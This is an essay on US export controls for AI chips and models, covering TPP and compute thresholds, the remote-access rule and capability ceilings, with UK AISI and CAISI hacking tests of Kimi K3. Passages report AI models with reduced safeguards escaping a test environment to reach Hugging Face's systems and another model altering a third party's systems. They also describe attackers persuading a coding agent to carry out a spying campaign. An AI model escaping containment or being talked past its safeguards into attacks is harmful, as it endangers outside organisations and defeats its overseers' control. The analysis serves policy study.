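By late 2025 Nvidia's best chips were much more powerful than the H200, and the US government decided to let some H200s go to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the 4,800 TPP limit, so exporters still need a licence, but it changed how officials review applications. They now consider sales to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

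The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of about 4,800, is well within both limits. The rule also names AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of about 6,000. Once again the limits appear to have been set around a particular product, this time just above its figures. Nvidia's B200, at roughly 36,000 and 8,000, exceeds both. Memory bandwidth now has its own limit. The rule sets no limit on the speed of chip-to-chip links, which were central to the 2022 rule, but applicants must report it.

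Meeting the two limits only gets an application a hearing. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the exporter has to certify a long list of other things:

- **Supply.** Sales to China will not delay any American order or take foundry capacity from chips for American users.
- **Volume.** Total exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers since launch.
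- **Users.** No military, weapons or blacklisted party will own the chips or use them remotely. The exporter must name remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.
- **Models.** A cloud company that buys the chips will not pass weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will check a sample from every shipment, on American soil, before it leaves.

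The condition on weights is unusual because it uses the sale of a chip to control what happens to a model. It applies to dangerous and harmless models alike, so it still falls short of a capability-level control.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that a tariff increase using the same performance thresholds was introduced in parallel. Officials still presume refusal for chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China, and for chips that a Chinese company wants for a data centre outside China. An H200 for a firm's building in Shanghai therefore gets a more favourable review than one for the same firm's building in Malaysia. The rule doesn't explain this difference, though the reason may be to keep Chinese companies from building up capacity abroad.

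### How blunt the rules were

Critics often call chip controls blunt. If the word means a flat ban, it fits some of these rules much better than others.

| Rule | Chips it applied to | Treatment of a sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 4,800 or more, with links of 600 GB/s or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| October 2023, upper tier | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 at high density | Licence, with a presumption of denial for data-centre chips |
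| October 2023, lower tier | Slower or less dense data-centre chips | No licence if BIS raised no objection within 25 days |
| April 2025 | H20 and chips matching its memory or link speed | Licence, which BIS at first refused |
| January 2026 | Chips under 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth | Licence, case by case, with conditions |

The October 2022 rule came closest to a ban, and the April 2025 letter worked as a ban on the H20 until BIS allowed sales again that August. Even the 2022 rule was stricter on some chips and transfers than on others. It put weaker chips, from 8 trillion operations per second upwards, in a separate entry that restricted only sales to a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea. BIS also exempted deemed exports, such as sharing chip technology with a Chinese engineer employed by an American firm, from the new licence requirement.

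The October 2023 rule made finer distinctions. It left out gaming chips and others not designed or marketed for data centres, as long as their TPP was under 4,800. Exporters could ship faster gaming chips to China after the same 25-day notice as the lower tier, though not to military users. The rule also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries, largely to stop chips from reaching China through them, but most buyers there could expect approval unless they were subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

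Some exporters had the opposite complaint, that the rules were too intricate. One told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the October 2022 text, and that smaller firms would give up lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed, but it simplified the calculation, and in April 2024 it had to publish a rule correcting errors in the 2023 one. A limit with four combinations of speed and density is hard to call crude, but it doesn't distinguish between uses. A chip has the same TPP whether its owner trains a weather model or a weapon-design model, so BIS has to rely on the end-use and end-user conditions around the limit to tell those buyers apart.

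### The number of chips

All the thresholds in 3A090 apply to one chip at a time, while developers train leading models on tens of thousands. A buyer of 100,000 H20s gets a combined TPP of about 237 million, equal to that of about 15,000 H100s, and as much total memory bandwidth as about 119,000 H100s. Before April 2025, the chip limits did not require a licence for that order. Ansari makes the general point that chip controls rely on somebody being able to stop buyers from pooling weaker chips, but do not provide a way to do it.

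When chips need a licence, officials can see the quantities involved. The regulations require applicants to state the total TPP of each item and attach a purchase order, according to an August 2026 copy on CustomsMobile, and BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity ordered. The January 2026 volume cap goes further by limiting China's purchases of each chip model to half the number American customers have bought, so the allowance grows with American sales. BIS explained the conditions as a way to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Because the cap is relative, it does not stop a buyer from reaching any particular amount of computing, however dangerous, as long as American customers have bought enough.

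## Licences triggered by an amount of computing

A limit on the speed of one chip does little to restrict a customer who buys a hundred thousand slower ones. Governments have therefore also set limits on amounts of computing, measured either as the operations used to train one model (in FLOP) or as the installed performance available to a customer (in TPP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the number of operations to the distance a car travels. In that comparison, installed performance corresponds to the car's speed.

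An inspector enforcing a limit on computing can count the chips in a building, but has to rely on a developer's records to learn how many operations a training run used. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and owners to report any cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

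### Estimating the operations in a training run

Developers usually estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the weights), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

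Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so the formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure Meta published.

For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N in the formula should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With N at 37 billion, the estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A regulator who used all 671 billion would get 6 × 10^25, about eighteen times too high.

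A developer knows N and D before the run starts, so it can tell in advance whether the run will cross a threshold. Pistillo and colleagues see this as one of the main attractions of training thresholds, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

### The 10^25 and 10^26 lines

Governments have mostly chosen one of two numbers.

| Rule | Training threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status |
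|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Reports to the US government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Notification, safety evaluation, incident reports | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26, and a cost above $100 million | Safety duties | Vetoed |
| ECCN 4E091 (January 2025) | 10^26, closed weights only | Export licence | Never enforced, removed November 2026 |
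| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Incident reports, and a safety framework from the largest developers | In force |

Only ECCN 4E091 was an export control. The others impose duties on developers, wherever their customers are.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the European one, which makes a large difference to who has to comply. Training Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times the European threshold but less than two-fifths of the American one. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations. In January 2025, 10^26 was about double the computing used to train the largest models for which public estimates existed, so the American threshold was set for the next generation of models, while the European one covered many that were already on sale.

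One can defend the gap because the two rules have different consequences. A developer that crosses the European threshold has to notify the European Commission and test its model, but can keep selling it. A licence requirement can stop a sale, which is a reason to apply it to fewer models. California's legislature tried to narrow its first bill further by adding the cost condition. Pistillo and colleagues note that the final text also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

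### The AI Diffusion Rule's chip caps

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the most ambitious attempt to control exports by quantity. BIS published it in the last week of the Biden administration. According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving buyers who accepted security conditions access to the best US models and the large clusters needed to train them.

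The rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide but relaxed the requirement depending on the country. Buyers from the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, faced no cap on what they installed at home. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes still faced a presumption of denial. All other countries, including India, Switzerland and Singapore, faced a cap.

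For each country in this middle group, BIS would approve up to 790 million TPP in total through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. A single buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these small orders did not count towards the cap. Data-centre companies that met security standards could apply for separate and much larger allowances, reaching about 5 billion TPP per company in each country by the end of 2027. A company from the United States or an allied country could instead get a general authorisation if it kept at least three-quarters of its computing in those countries and no more than 7 per cent in any other country.

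A company's group depended on its ultimate parent as well as its location. SemiAnalysis pointed out that the Swedish carmaker Volvo would have counted as Chinese because the Chinese company Geely owns most of it.

The caps were too high to stop a country from training a leading model, since one owner with 50,000 H100s could complete 10^26 operations in about two months. They could still affect where most of the world's AI computing was located. This made them more like a market-sharing rule than a limit on danger, much like the volume cap that BIS later attached to H200 sales.

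### ECCN 4E091 and the moving line for model weights

The same rule created the first US classification for model weights, ECCN 4E091. This classification covered closed (unpublished) weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Sending these weights abroad would have required a licence, with an exception for most companies from allied countries.

BIS excluded published weights because it judged that their economic and social benefits currently outweighed the risks. Requiring a licence for a closed model made little sense if anyone could download a more powerful open-weight one, so BIS also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model.

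This exemption let the threshold move without a new rule. In January 2025 the largest well-documented open-weight model was Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the exemption made no difference to closed models above 10^26. If Meta or a Chinese company had then published a model trained on 3 × 10^26 operations, less capable closed models would have dropped out of the control the same day. BIS had tied its threshold to what Goodman and colleagues, writing about supercomputers, called the lower bound. As a result, a developer in any country could weaken an American export control by publishing the weights of a sufficiently capable model.

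A further exemption covered models built from published weights, as long as the additional training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the training total, whichever was higher. This limit was generous, since 10^25 operations is about three times the computing used for DeepSeek-V3's entire pre-training, by the 6ND estimate.

Companies never had to comply with these requirements. Most obligations were due to start on 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS removed most of it, including ECCN 4E091. Morrison Foerster describes uncertainty in the meantime over parts of the rule that had written older BIS guidance into law.

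The Trump administration considered a quantity-based replacement. Tom's Hardware reported on a draft that would have set a simplified process for shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, required a licence and prior approval for larger orders, and required buyers of 200,000 or more to invest in the United States. The rule BIS issued in November 2026 was narrower and focused on who rents the chips.

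### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

BIS's view that cloud computing falls outside its rules dates to a January 2009 opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still does not treat renting out computing as an export, but its new rule regulates the chips in a data centre according to whom the data centre serves. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they are for a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials review applications case by case.

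"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The total covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster define as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator serving a Chinese customer therefore cannot avoid the rule by splitting 900 H100s equally among three linked buildings.

The rule is less clear about whether to add together the computing provided to different customers. Its summary refers to computing for "companies", while its background section refers to computing for "an entity". A data centre with ten Chinese tenants renting 100 H100s each would need a licence under the first wording but might not under the second. Morrison Foerster advise operators to consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest, and suggest that companies comment on how BIS calculates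 the total.

The control also applies to later changes of use. If an Indonesian operator imports 5,000 chips for local banks and two years later leases 1,000 of them to a company in Hangzhou, it then needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove this requirement, because the usual exemption for products with a small share of US content does not apply.

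Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". That wording points more clearly to limits on future purchases than to penalties for past ones. BIS also made claims about whether some earlier arrangements had been lawful, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

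Regardless of the 12,000,000 threshold, exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Buyers with a US parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The exporter must do this monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

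The rule does not cover at least two large uses of computing. One is commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products, because BIS does not regard them as the same kind of threat. These systems can use many chips, so an official who sees a large Chinese-leased cluster will have to find out what runs on it. The other is computing inside the United States. The control applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from overseas. If the aim is to keep large-scale computing from Chinese developers, this gap is odd, although American officials can inspect a data centre in Texas more easily than one in Johor.

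### How much training 12 million TPP allows

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so it takes about 758 of them to reach the threshold of 12,000,000. Nvidia's newer B200 is rated at roughly 36,000, so it takes about 333, which fit in five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

To convert this to a training run, divide 12,000,000 by the bit length of 16. The result is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. No training run keeps its chips fully busy. Meta reported between 38 and 43 per cent of the theoretical maximum for Llama 3.1 405B, so 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption, and it leaves about 3 × 10^17 useful operations per second. At that rate:

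- 10^25 operations take about 33 million seconds, or 13 months.
- 10^26 operations take about 10 and a half years.

The table shows the same calculation for other US thresholds based on installed performance. The conversion for the 2023 reporting threshold uses 16 bits because the executive order did not specify a bit length.

| Threshold | TPP | H100s | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
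| Remote access (2026) | 12 million | 758 | 13 months | 10.6 years |
| Diffusion Rule, small orders per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 6 months | 4.7 years |
| Diffusion Rule, country cap to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 6 days | 2 months |
| Executive Order 14110, cluster reports | 1.6 billion | 101,000 | 3 days | 1 month |

The remote-access threshold is therefore far too low to be a direct test for frontier training. Finishing a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s, or 43 times the threshold. Even a run of 10^25 operations would take about 3,250 in the same time. If BIS had wanted to stop only the largest training runs, it could have let Chinese companies rent several thousand chips at a time.

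The number makes more sense as a general limit on the amount of computing. BIS says the purpose is to prevent access to computing that can be used for "training or running" advanced models, and running a model takes much less computing than training it. A cluster of 758 H100s has about 60,000 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Even at a tenth of its theoretical speed, the cluster could produce about a million tokens per second with a model of that kind. A low threshold also makes it harder to assemble a large training run from many small rentals, and it limits the experiments that come before such a run.

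The threshold still allows large training runs. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A customer just under the threshold could have used that many hours in about five months. DeepSeek's figure excludes its earlier research and failed experiments, so the whole project would have taken longer. But a company willing to take that time could rent enough computing without a licence to match one of the best open-weight models of late 2024.

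A count of operations, unlike TPP, also ignores bit length. An H100 works twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a developer who trained entirely at 8 bits could reach 10^25 operations in six to seven months under the same TPP limit, assuming the same utilisation. On chips that support 4-bit arithmetic, it could take just over three months. Each low-precision operation may contribute less to the model, but developers have learnt to use them with little loss, and DeepSeek trained V3 largely at 8 bits.

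### Why the same amount of computing buys more ability

A threshold in training operations is useful only if the number of operations tracks what a model can do. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 came out five months apart, and V3 took less than a tenth as many operations to train. In DeepSeek's own comparison, V3 matched or beat the Llama model on most benchmarks. The European threshold falls between the two and covers only the Llama model, the weaker one. Moonshot's Kimi K2, one of the best open-weight models when it came out in July 2025, is also well below the threshold. It uses 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^24 operations.

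Large American developers have gained from efficiency too. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training computing for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, its less capable predecessor. An earlier Epoch study, based on language models up to 2023, found that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If that pace continued, performance that took 10^26 operations to reach in January 2025 took about 1.5 × 10^25 by November 2026. The extrapolation is rough, but even the slowest rate in the range implies a drop of about two-thirds.

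Meanwhile, developers have more chips and train larger models, so more models cross any fixed threshold. The two trends require opposite corrections. A government that wants to regulate only the leading developers should raise its threshold, while one that worries about a particular dangerous ability should lower it.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the developer reinforces the attempts that succeed, has made the count of training operations harder to interpret. DeepSeek used it in January 2025 to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. During this training, an experimental version called R1-Zero went from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent on a US mathematics competition for secondary-school students. The company later put the computing for this stage, including the final R1, at 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 per cent of what V3 had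 taken, so even a count of every operation would have risen only slightly.

California's SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, and the EU AI Act counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Counting reinforcement learning matters more as developers use more computing for it. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI said that Grok 4 had received about as much reinforcement learning as pre-training. Including reinforcement learning corrects the total for models like Grok 4, but the total still doesn't reflect the jump in capability from DeepSeek's V3 to R1, which took little extra computing.

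**Distillation**, or training on another model's answers, weakens the link between ability and computing even more. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1. The fine-tuned model scored 72.6 per cent on the same mathematics competition, compared with 47 per cent when DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the Alibaba model. If each example was 10,000 tokens long and the model went through them twice, the 6ND formula gives about 3 × 10^21 operations for the fine-tuning, less than a thousandth of the European threshold.

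If a regulator added the teacher's computing to the student's, almost any model trained on AI-written text would have an enormous total, and its developer might be unable to calculate it because the teacher may belong to a competitor. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anything the companies gained this way required very few computing operations of their own.

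**Computing at run time** does not count towards training thresholds, because it happens after training. In early 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute reported on AI agents attempting a simulated attack on a company network. Raising the allowance for one attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved progress by up to 59 per cent, with no change to the model. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, processing 100 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^19 operations, or one five-millionth of a training threshold of 10^26.

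Limits on installed performance work better here, because a chip counts towards the 12,000,000 TPP whether it is training a model, generating attempts for reinforcement learning or running an agent. Such a limit mainly affects how many attempts a customer can make at once, and at the rate above, the permitted cluster could still process enough tokens each day for several hundred attempts of 100 million tokens each. Reinforcement learning also makes the cluster easier to divide, since separate groups of chips can generate attempts without constantly swapping results. A developer could rent these groups from unconnected companies, and BIS would then have to decide whether the developer's own software made those data centres "linked". Better algorithms also weaken limits on installed performance, because they let a customer do more with the same 758 chips.

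### The case for a threshold as a filter

Supporters of training thresholds accept most of these objections. Pistillo and colleagues write that training compute does not track every risk and is an imprecise indicator of how harmful a model may be. They defend the threshold as a filter that selects models for closer scrutiny, "rather than an end in and of itself", and want a mechanism for updating it. Large training runs cost millions of dollars, so a filter based on computing exempts university laboratories and small companies without anyone having to test their models.

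The EU AI Act comes fairly close to treating the amount of computing as a first filter. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have the most advanced capabilities, but its provider can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold. Officials can therefore correct mistakes in either direction, although somebody still has to notice a dangerous model that the filter missed.

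The argument is less convincing for an export control. If a reporting rule misses a dangerous model, the government may learn about it later and order tests, but if a licence rule misses one, the developer can lawfully send the weights abroad, and no later order will bring back the copies. Wrongly catching a harmless model also does more harm under a licence rule, because the exporter can lose a customer while it waits for a decision. A filter for exports would need a lower threshold to catch more of the dangerous models and a quick second test to release the harmless ones. ECCN 4E091 had a high threshold and no test of what the model could do.

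The remote-access rule looks more like a filter, since exceeding 12,000,000 TPP leads to case-by-case review. Officials can consider who the customer is and how much computing it wants to rent, but they have to decide on the chips before the customer has used them to train a model that officials could test.

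## Limits set by what a model can do

Once a model exists, officials can test it instead of estimating its ability from chips or operations. A capability ceiling turns the result of the test into an export rule. To write one, a regulator has to name an ability, choose a test for it, fix the conditions (such as the tools, the computing allowance, and whether safeguards are on) and state the level that triggers the rule. If s is the model's score under those conditions and L is the ceiling:

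The exporter needs a licence if s > L

A stricter rule would ban the export outright. The United States has issued neither rule, so the best evidence on how a capability limit might work comes from AI companies' safety policies and governments' tests of models.

### Absolute and relative ceilings

An absolute ceiling sets the limit at a fixed level of danger. For example, it might bar the export of any model that can break into a defended company network without human help. A relative ceiling ties the limit to the abilities of other models, so it rises as they improve. The limit could be the best score of any open-weight model, or the best score that any model had reached six months earlier.

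The argument for tying the ceiling to open-weight models, which BIS accepted in ECCN 4E091, is that there is little point in withholding what anyone can download. Such a ceiling can rise quickly. In November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. A ceiling tied to open-weight hacking ability would therefore have risen to about the level of Mythos 5, one of the two models that Washington briefly kept from foreigners in June. Restricting Mythos 5 had become less useful in those five months, even though the model was no less dangerous.

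A rule that keeps exports a set distance behind the frontier needs a way to measure that distance. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures it as the number of months between the release of an open-weight model and that of an earlier closed model with similar results. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November, a lag of almost seven months. GLM-5.2 would therefore break a rule requiring exports to stay six months behind if the lag were measured on the short tasks, but not if it were measured on the longer attacks.

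A rule that restricts models within a fixed distance of the best ones also protects a lead without targeting any particular harm. It can restrict harmless models because they are close to the best, while allowing the export of year-old models that are already dangerous.

### Raw ability and ability with safeguards on

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and those who host their own models also screen prompts and ban suspicious users. A capability limit can apply to what the model can do without these safeguards or to what a user can get from it with them in place.

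Whether a limit applies to raw ability or takes safeguards into account can decide whether a company may export its best product. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and OpenAI released it broadly in September 2026 with stronger protections. A ceiling on raw ability at that level would have required a licence for foreign users. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI considers safeguards when it judges the likelihood of severe harm. It requires them before deploying a model at the "High" level, and both during development and before deployment for a model at the Critical level.

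The right measure for an export rule depends on whether a developer exports a model's weights or only access to it. For weights, the right measure is raw ability, because anyone who holds them can train away the refusals, sometimes within minutes (MacCarthy 2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*), and the developer can no longer watch or ban users. A hosted model keeps its safeguards, so it seems fair to count them.

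But people can find ways round safeguards. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, that had persuaded Anthropic's coding agent it was doing defensive testing. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the agent then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, and the campaign succeeded against a few of them. Scoring a model with its safeguards on therefore requires testers who try hard to defeat them, and the score can go out of date when somebody publishes a new trick.

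### How companies word their thresholds

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers and lists capability thresholds as the first element they share. The policies are mostly voluntary and cover each company's own models, but they show how people who work with these systems describe dangerous capabilities.

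OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists two abilities, either of which puts a model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. The first is finding unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and building working attacks on them, without human involvement. The second is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. Words such as "many" and "hardened" leave room for judgement.

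Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would have to recruit in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed baseline matters because a comparison with last month's model would nearly always show a small difference, even if many such differences could together make a weapon possible.

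The policy's threshold for automated AI research is harder to turn into an export rule. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, models that normally advance 9-fold in a year, measured in effective computing, would advance 81-fold at the doubled rate. An inspector can't detect this acceleration by examining a model's weights, because it depends on the laboratory using the model, its staff and its chips. A foreign buyer with few chips might get no such acceleration from the same weights.

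The *Frontier Safety Framework* from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets capability levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research.

Companies have also changed their thresholds as models got close to them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, less than two weeks after the company concluded that Astra might be Critical. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic's first policy tied each level of ability to required protections and promised a pause if the company could not provide them in time. In February 2026 Anthropic separated its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, careless ones would set the pace of development.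 An export ceiling would bind every developer in one country, so it would solve that problem only within that country.

### From a named harm to a decision

A regulator who has named a harm needs a proxy test for it. Testers can't have a model release a pathogen, so they give it related problems, or compare novices who have the model with novices who don't. Hacking is easier to test directly, because engineers can build a network for the model to attack. But Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

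To draw out everything the model can do, testers then have to switch off its safeguards, give it suitable tools and allow it plenty of computing power. This is risky. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in an environment the company believed was sealed, had reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MacCarthy describes a similar case in which an outside testing firm misconfigured its systems and a Meta model altered the systems of another company. A government that required such tests before every export would need laboratories that can contain the models.

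Next the regulator sets the level and a margin, m, to allow for ability the tests missed:

The exporter needs a licence if s + m > L

Companies already use such a margin, though they don't quantify it. OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out the Critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies protections before a model reaches its critical levels.

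Exporters who faced criminal penalties would want a clear limit, but well-informed people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

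The decision also needs an expiry date. A new version, better tools or more computing power can take a model over the capability limit, so the rule has to specify which changes require a new test. Once the weights are public, the developer may not know about these changes. Officials can keep testing the strongest modified versions they find, but they can no longer prevent the model's export.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

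Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its hacking ability. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. A US export rule would not have stopped a Chinese developer, but the results show the kind of evidence a regulator would have.

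One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model is given a known flaw and tries to build an attack from it in stages, which include reproducing a crash, reading and writing memory at will and, finally, running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 reached the final stage on none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20.

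The other test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

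The table applies five possible ceilings to these results.

| The rule requires a licence if the model... | Kimi K3's result | Licence? |
|---|---|---|
| runs any code it likes on at least one ExploitBench task | 0 of 41 | No |
| completes The Last Ones at least once in ten attempts | 1 of 10 | Yes |
| completes The Last Ones at least five times in ten attempts | 1 of 10 | No |
| beats the best open-weight model on ExploitBench | 32 per cent against 24 | Yes |
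| comes within ten steps of the leading models on The Last Ones | 11.5 steps behind | No |

Each of these ceilings is reasonable, but they give different results for the same model in the same week. A ceiling meant to protect well-defended targets would probably use the top of the ExploitBench ladder, and Kimi K3 would fall below it. The model would exceed a ceiling meant to protect small firms with poor security. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. They also warned that a real attack would be harder, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

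The ranking would also depend on whether models are tested with their safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but the American models ran with theirs off. With safeguards on, the American models might have scored below Kimi K3. A limit based on those scores could then have restricted Kimi K3 while leaving the American models unrestricted, even though they are better at hacking with safeguards off.

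### How uncertainty would affect the decision

Forty-one tasks and ten attempts are small samples. If the ExploitBench tasks are a random sample of such problems, Kimi K3's score of 32 per cent has a margin of error of up to 14 points either way. If the ceiling were 40 per cent, the model's true score could be on either side of it, and whether it needed a licence would depend on who had to prove the case. It would need one if the exporter had to show that the model was under the ceiling, because 46 per cent is still possible, but not if the government had to show that it was over.

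The burden of proof should probably fall on the exporter of a model's weights, because nobody can recall the weights once they are exported. For a hosted model, the government can wait for better evidence, because the provider can withdraw access later.

By this rough calculation, chance could also explain Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2. But the comparison is more reliable than it looks because both models faced the same tasks, and Kimi K3 was ahead on the simulated network too.

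A model that fails all 41 tasks may still have some ability. One that could take over the target in 7 per cent of similar cases would fail all 41 about one time in twenty. An attacker who used that model on ten such flaws would have roughly an even chance of succeeding at least once.

The rule that catches any model completing The Last Ones once in ten attempts is especially sensitive to luck. A model with a true success rate of one in ten would fail all ten attempts about 35 per cent of the time and so would not be caught. More attempts would make the result more reliable. According to UK AISI, a full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so a hundred runs would cost roughly $4,600 to $8,500. Ten successes in a hundred runs would put the true rate between about 5 and 18 per cent, compared with a range of under 1 to about 45 per cent for one success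 in ten.

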